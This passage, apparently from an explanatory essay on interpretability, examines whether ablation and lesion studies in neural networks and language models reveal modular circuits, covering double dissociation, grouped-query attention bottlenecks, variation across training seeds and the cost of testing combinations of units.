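which is 9/4 = 2.25 for the first unit. If all the ratios are far below 1, no single removal matters much. In a network with ten inputs and ten outputs, many ratios were far above 1 with 30 hidden units, but very few were above 1 with 100. Bullinaria estimates that avoiding such artefacts can take tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units.

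A very large network can still fail to meet the condition, because the condition concerns the ratios. The language models that collapse after losing a few critical neurons have billions of parameters, but some of their activations are thousands of times larger than is typical. A double dissociation in such a model could still come from a few dominant units, so a researcher should measure the ratios before assuming that the model's size rules this out.

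Bullinaria also found an exception to the 1995 result. If irregular items appeared about 30 times as often as regular ones in training, light damage mostly broke regular items and heavy damage mostly broke irregular ones. He could therefore produce a double dissociation in a single distributed network by choosing the right amounts of damage. English may contain a similar balance, because rare irregular words tend to become regular or drop out of the language. Researchers can check for this artefact by plotting performance on each task against the amount of damage. If the curves cross, two different amounts of damage to the same units can look like injuries to two modules.

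Failing to find a double dissociation is also weak evidence that a network lacks modules. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network of 400 units that contains two modules of 100 units each. If a lesion removes 20 units at random, it has about a 0.3% chance of missing the second module entirely. If it removes 40, the chance is about one in 200,000. A smaller lesion is more likely to spare one module, but it may do too little harm to the other to be noticed. A large network could therefore have clear modules that random damage would almost never reveal. Modules may be easier to find in brains, because neurons with a common function often lie close together, so one injury hits many of them.

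### Plaut's counterexample

*Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995) reported a double dissociation in a network with no separable components. The network belonged to the same family as the deep dyslexia models and turned the spelling of 40 words into meaning and then into sound. Cutting connections from the letters to the hidden units mainly harmed the reading of abstract words. Cutting connections to the clean-up units, which correct a rough meaning, mainly harmed the reading of concrete words. Human patients show both patterns. One read 55% of abstract words but 36% of concrete ones, and another read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones.

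The difference arose because the modellers gave concrete words many features of meaning and abstract words few. The clean-up loop had more features to use with concrete words, so those words depended more on the loop, while abstract words depended more on the direct path from the letters. Both parts of the network processed both kinds of word, but to different degrees.

Bullinaria replies that this agrees with the 1995 result, and that the only dispute is whether to call the two damaged locations modules. He would rather stop using the word, since some psychologists reserve it for innate, sealed-off systems and others do not. His reply is fair, because the two sets of connections do have different roles, but he also concedes Plaut's main point that a researcher who inferred separate parts for abstract and concrete words from the failures would have been wrong about the network's structure.

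Individual lesions also vary widely around these averages. According to Magnuson (2023), random damage to either pathway in Plaut's network could produce either deficit. The hidden and clean-up layers had only ten units each, so a few influential units may have caused some of these reversals. *Stochastic double dissociations in distributed models of semantic memory* (1999) describes a larger test, with 1,000 random lesions in each network. On average, a double dissociation between living and non-living things required modular structure, but the researchers could find one in every network by picking rare lesions out of the thousand. Two striking lesions are therefore poor evidence of modules unless the researcher also reports how many others they tried and what effects those had.

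### Selective damage in language models

Researchers who study language models usually score the units first and remove those that seem to matter for a task, rather than removing units at random. This makes selective damage much easier to find. Li and Subramani tested whether the resulting circuits are *consistent*, meaning that the same units matter from one example to the next, and *specific*, meaning that removing them harms one task more than others.

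A task's circuit consisted of the units that scored in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 examples of the task. The scores came from two methods, one that averages slopes along a path and one that passes relevance scores backward through the layers. Consistency is the average share of an example's top-scoring units that belong to the circuit. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses from removing its own circuit than from removing another task's.

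| Measure | Scoring method | Heads and MLP blocks | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | Averaged slopes | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Consistency (median) | Relevance scores | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap | Averaged slopes | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap | Relevance scores | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The gaps for single neurons are large enough to produce double dissociations between many pairs of tasks. This doesn't conflict with the 1995 result, which concerned random damage. It also doesn't mean that each task has a module. If a task such as addition had a fixed module of neurons, most examples of the task should use it, but about 96% of the neurons that score highly for a given example are outside the task's circuit.

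The same heads and MLP blocks matter in nearly every example of a task, largely because they matter for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks, each containing thousands of neurons, so removing one because it matters for addition also removes whatever it does for science questions. The other three were heads, one of which was an attention sink.

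There were exceptions at both levels. Removing only the heads and blocks that belonged to the addition circuit and not to another task's circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. Removing the neurons selected for the "Mary and John" sentences left accuracy on those sentences unchanged, probably because that task depends mostly on attention heads.

Li and Subramani also tested learned features, which are combinations of neurons, in Gemma-2-2B. The features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. The neuron is the obvious unit to remove in a ten-unit network, but in these larger models, whether a task seems to have its own circuit depends on the size of the unit chosen.

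### Pythia and Qwen

Even if the inference is sound, the wiring found in one model may not exist in another. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared two families of language models on three tasks. One used "Mary and John" sentences, another tested induction heads on random tokens in which one token recurred, and the third used simple facts with one-token answers. Venkatesh ranked the attention heads and removed them in order until 80% of the performance was gone.

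| Model | Names | Repeated tokens | Facts this model knows | Facts its whole family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | Could not do the task | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Model size does not predict the number of removals well. The largest Pythia model needed more removals than the middle-sized one for repeated tokens but far fewer for the facts it had learned. Venkatesh concludes that the type of attention matters more than the number of parameters, and that large models with the right type may be easier to understand than researchers assume.

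The proposed cause is a design called *grouped-query attention*. An attention head compares a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each earlier token, and the match determines how much attention pⱼ token j receives. The head's output is the weighted sum of the tokens' *values*:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ vⱼ

Every attention head in Pythia has its own keys and values, but in Qwen2.5 several heads with separate queries share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. Setting the shared values to zero makes the output of every head in the group zero, whatever its query. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads in each layer but only two key-value heads, so removing one key-value head can disable six query heads.

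This creates a real bottleneck, but it also makes the counts hard to compare. In all three Qwen models, the head that the paper lists as most important for facts is the first in its group. This would be expected if removing any head silenced its whole group, because the heads would tie and the program would list the first. One removal in Qwen would then equal six or seven in Pythia. On the name task, the single removal in Qwen would silence more heads than the two to five that had to be removed in Pythia. For repeated tokens, six removals could silence up to 36 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 42 in the 7B model, compared with 22 and 28 in the larger Pythia models. A clear difference would remain only for facts, where the comparison with Pythia-6.9B depends on which facts Venkatesh used.

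Venkatesh acknowledges that, besides attention, the families differed in training data, tokenizers and training methods, and that only matched models trained with and without shared keys and values could isolate the cause. The fact tests also differed, since Pythia had to complete a sentence while Qwen had to answer a question. There were 84 facts that all the Pythia models got right, and 230 that all the Qwen models did.

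The result for the smallest Qwen model is uncertain because the paper's table lists one removal for factual recall, but the text also gives eight. Venkatesh describes a sudden transition between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, from a partly distributed circuit to a single bottleneck. If the table is right, the number of removals shows no such transition. There is other evidence for it, though. Removing attention in layer 0, the first layer, lowered accuracy on facts by 36.4% in the 0.5B model, 97.2% in the 1.5B model and 92.8% in the 7B model. But the paper attributes these figures to a single key-value head in one place and to the whole layer in another.

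### A circuit or the whole model?

In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both names and facts was in layer 0. Every later layer depends on layer 0's output, so damage there could disrupt language processing in general. The name results are consistent with this. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, zeroing that head lowered the margin between the right and the wrong name from 1.37 to −1.03. Losing all information about which name is right should bring the margin to about zero. Instead, the damaged model scored the wrong name well above the right one, a sign that the zeros had distorted what later layers computed.

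The controls do not show whether layer 0 matters for these tasks in particular or for everything the model does. On the name task, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer, which did no harm. This shows that removing just any head isn't enough to cause the failure, but a fair control would remove a random head from layer 0. On facts, removing heads in other layers did not lower the 1.5B model's accuracy, which leaves the same question open. Measuring perplexity on ordinary text after the same removal would help answer it, as would replacing the values with their means instead of zeros.

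The smallest Qwen model provides better evidence of a bottleneck for names. Its top head is in layer 23, the last layer, so removing it can disrupt only the one MLP block that follows. Removing it still made the margin slightly negative.

Venkatesh argues that Qwen's circuits would suit safety monitoring because the same head dominates for easy and difficult facts, whereas Pythia's top heads change. In Li and Subramani's terms, this is consistency. A monitor would also need specificity, because a head that every task needs would be perfectly consistent but would not show which task the model was doing. Like Qwen, the models Li and Subramani tested share keys and values between heads, yet their circuits of heads and blocks were mostly not specific.

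### The same task, trained again

Two networks with the same design and training data can also differ if they start from different random weights. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks, such as remembering bits and producing sine waves. Among networks that performed equally well, they compared the weights, the way activity changed over time, and the responses to sequences twice as long as those in training. Before comparing the weights, they accounted for the arbitrary numbering of the neurons.

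Harder tasks made the networks' activity more alike but their weights more different. Huang and Rajan suggest that a demanding task leaves fewer workable ways to behave, while the sets of weights that produce this behaviour lie further apart. If so, a fixed point or cycle found in one network is more likely to appear in another than a particular connection is. Larger networks were more alike at all three levels when the researchers held constant how strongly training reshaped the networks' internal features. Penalties that favoured sparse or simple connections also made networks more alike at all three levels.

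This gives some hope of generalising from one large network, but Huang and Rajan compared only intact networks. Two networks with similar activity might still respond differently to a removal, for instance if only one has a backup for the removed unit. Copies of the fly network differed in this way when they lost their main motion-detecting cells.

For language models, Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examined heads that attend to the previous token, which supply the marks that induction heads rely on. Trott measured such a head by the average share of attention it gives to the token just before the current one:

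R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1), summed over i from 2 to n

One study examined nine random seeds for each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. In nearly all of these training runs, strong attention from each token to the one before it appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. A single curve based on training time explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score for this kind of attention.

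The heads' locations were much less regular. In the 14-million-parameter model, they usually formed in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others. A researcher who found an important head in one copy and removed the head with the same number from another might remove something unrelated. Trott therefore distinguishes five ways in which two circuits can be "the same": they may do the same job, sit in similar places, appear at similar times in training, connect to other parts in similar ways, or have similar weights. The series dependence of an induction head on a previous-token head concerns how they connect, so it could hold in every copy even if the heads never had the same numbers. Trott measured only where the heads attend, though. Removing them in each seed would show whether the models also depend on them in the same way.

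### The cost of testing more units

If the location of important units does not carry over, researchers have to search each new model again. The number of runs with units removed depends on how much they want to learn about how the units interact. For n units, removing each one alone takes n runs, testing all pairs takes n(n − 1)/2, and testing every combination takes 2ⁿ − 1. Conditional co-ablation, the method that found GPT-2's backup heads, takes 2(n − s) + 1 runs for a primary set of s units. The table assumes s = 3.

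| Test | 10 units | 144 heads | 1,024 heads | 350,208 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope estimate | 1 backward pass | 1 backward pass | 1 backward pass | 1 backward pass |
| Each unit alone | 10 | 144 | 1,024 | 350,208 |
| Conditional, one primary set | 15 | 283 | 2,043 | 700,411 |
| All pairs | 45 | 10,296 | 523,776 | 6.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| All combinations | 1,023 | 2 × 10⁴³ | 2 × 10³⁰⁸ | About 10¹⁰⁵⁴²³ |

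The last three columns correspond to GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and the largest set of neurons that Li and Subramani scored. At one second per run, removing every pair of Llama's heads would take six days. Removing the neurons one at a time would take four days, running a conditional test on them would take eight days, and removing every pair of them would take more than 1,900 years. Each run has to cover enough test examples to give a reliable result. The slope estimate takes several passes if the researcher averages it along a path.

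The tests that need less computation can miss dependencies such as the one among the four critical neurons of the small Llama models. Conditional tests can detect larger groups, but only around a primary set that the researcher already knows. Using each unit in turn as the primary set would take as much computation as testing all the pairs.

A common compromise is to use slopes to choose a shortlist of units and then test those units thoroughly, but the shortlist depends heavily on the scoring method. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of units they share divided by the number in either. At the level of heads and blocks, the circuits that their two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that the averaged-slope method found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Changing the method altered the circuit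 more than changing the task did, which is a good reason to combine shortlists from several methods before testing the units.

Once the list is short enough, a researcher can test every combination, as in a small network. For the eleven heads that GPT-2 uses to move names, including the backups, this would take 2,047 runs, or 34 minutes at one second each. But the tests would only show what happens when the rest of the model is intact. They would not show which other parts supply the margin that remains when all eleven heads are removed.
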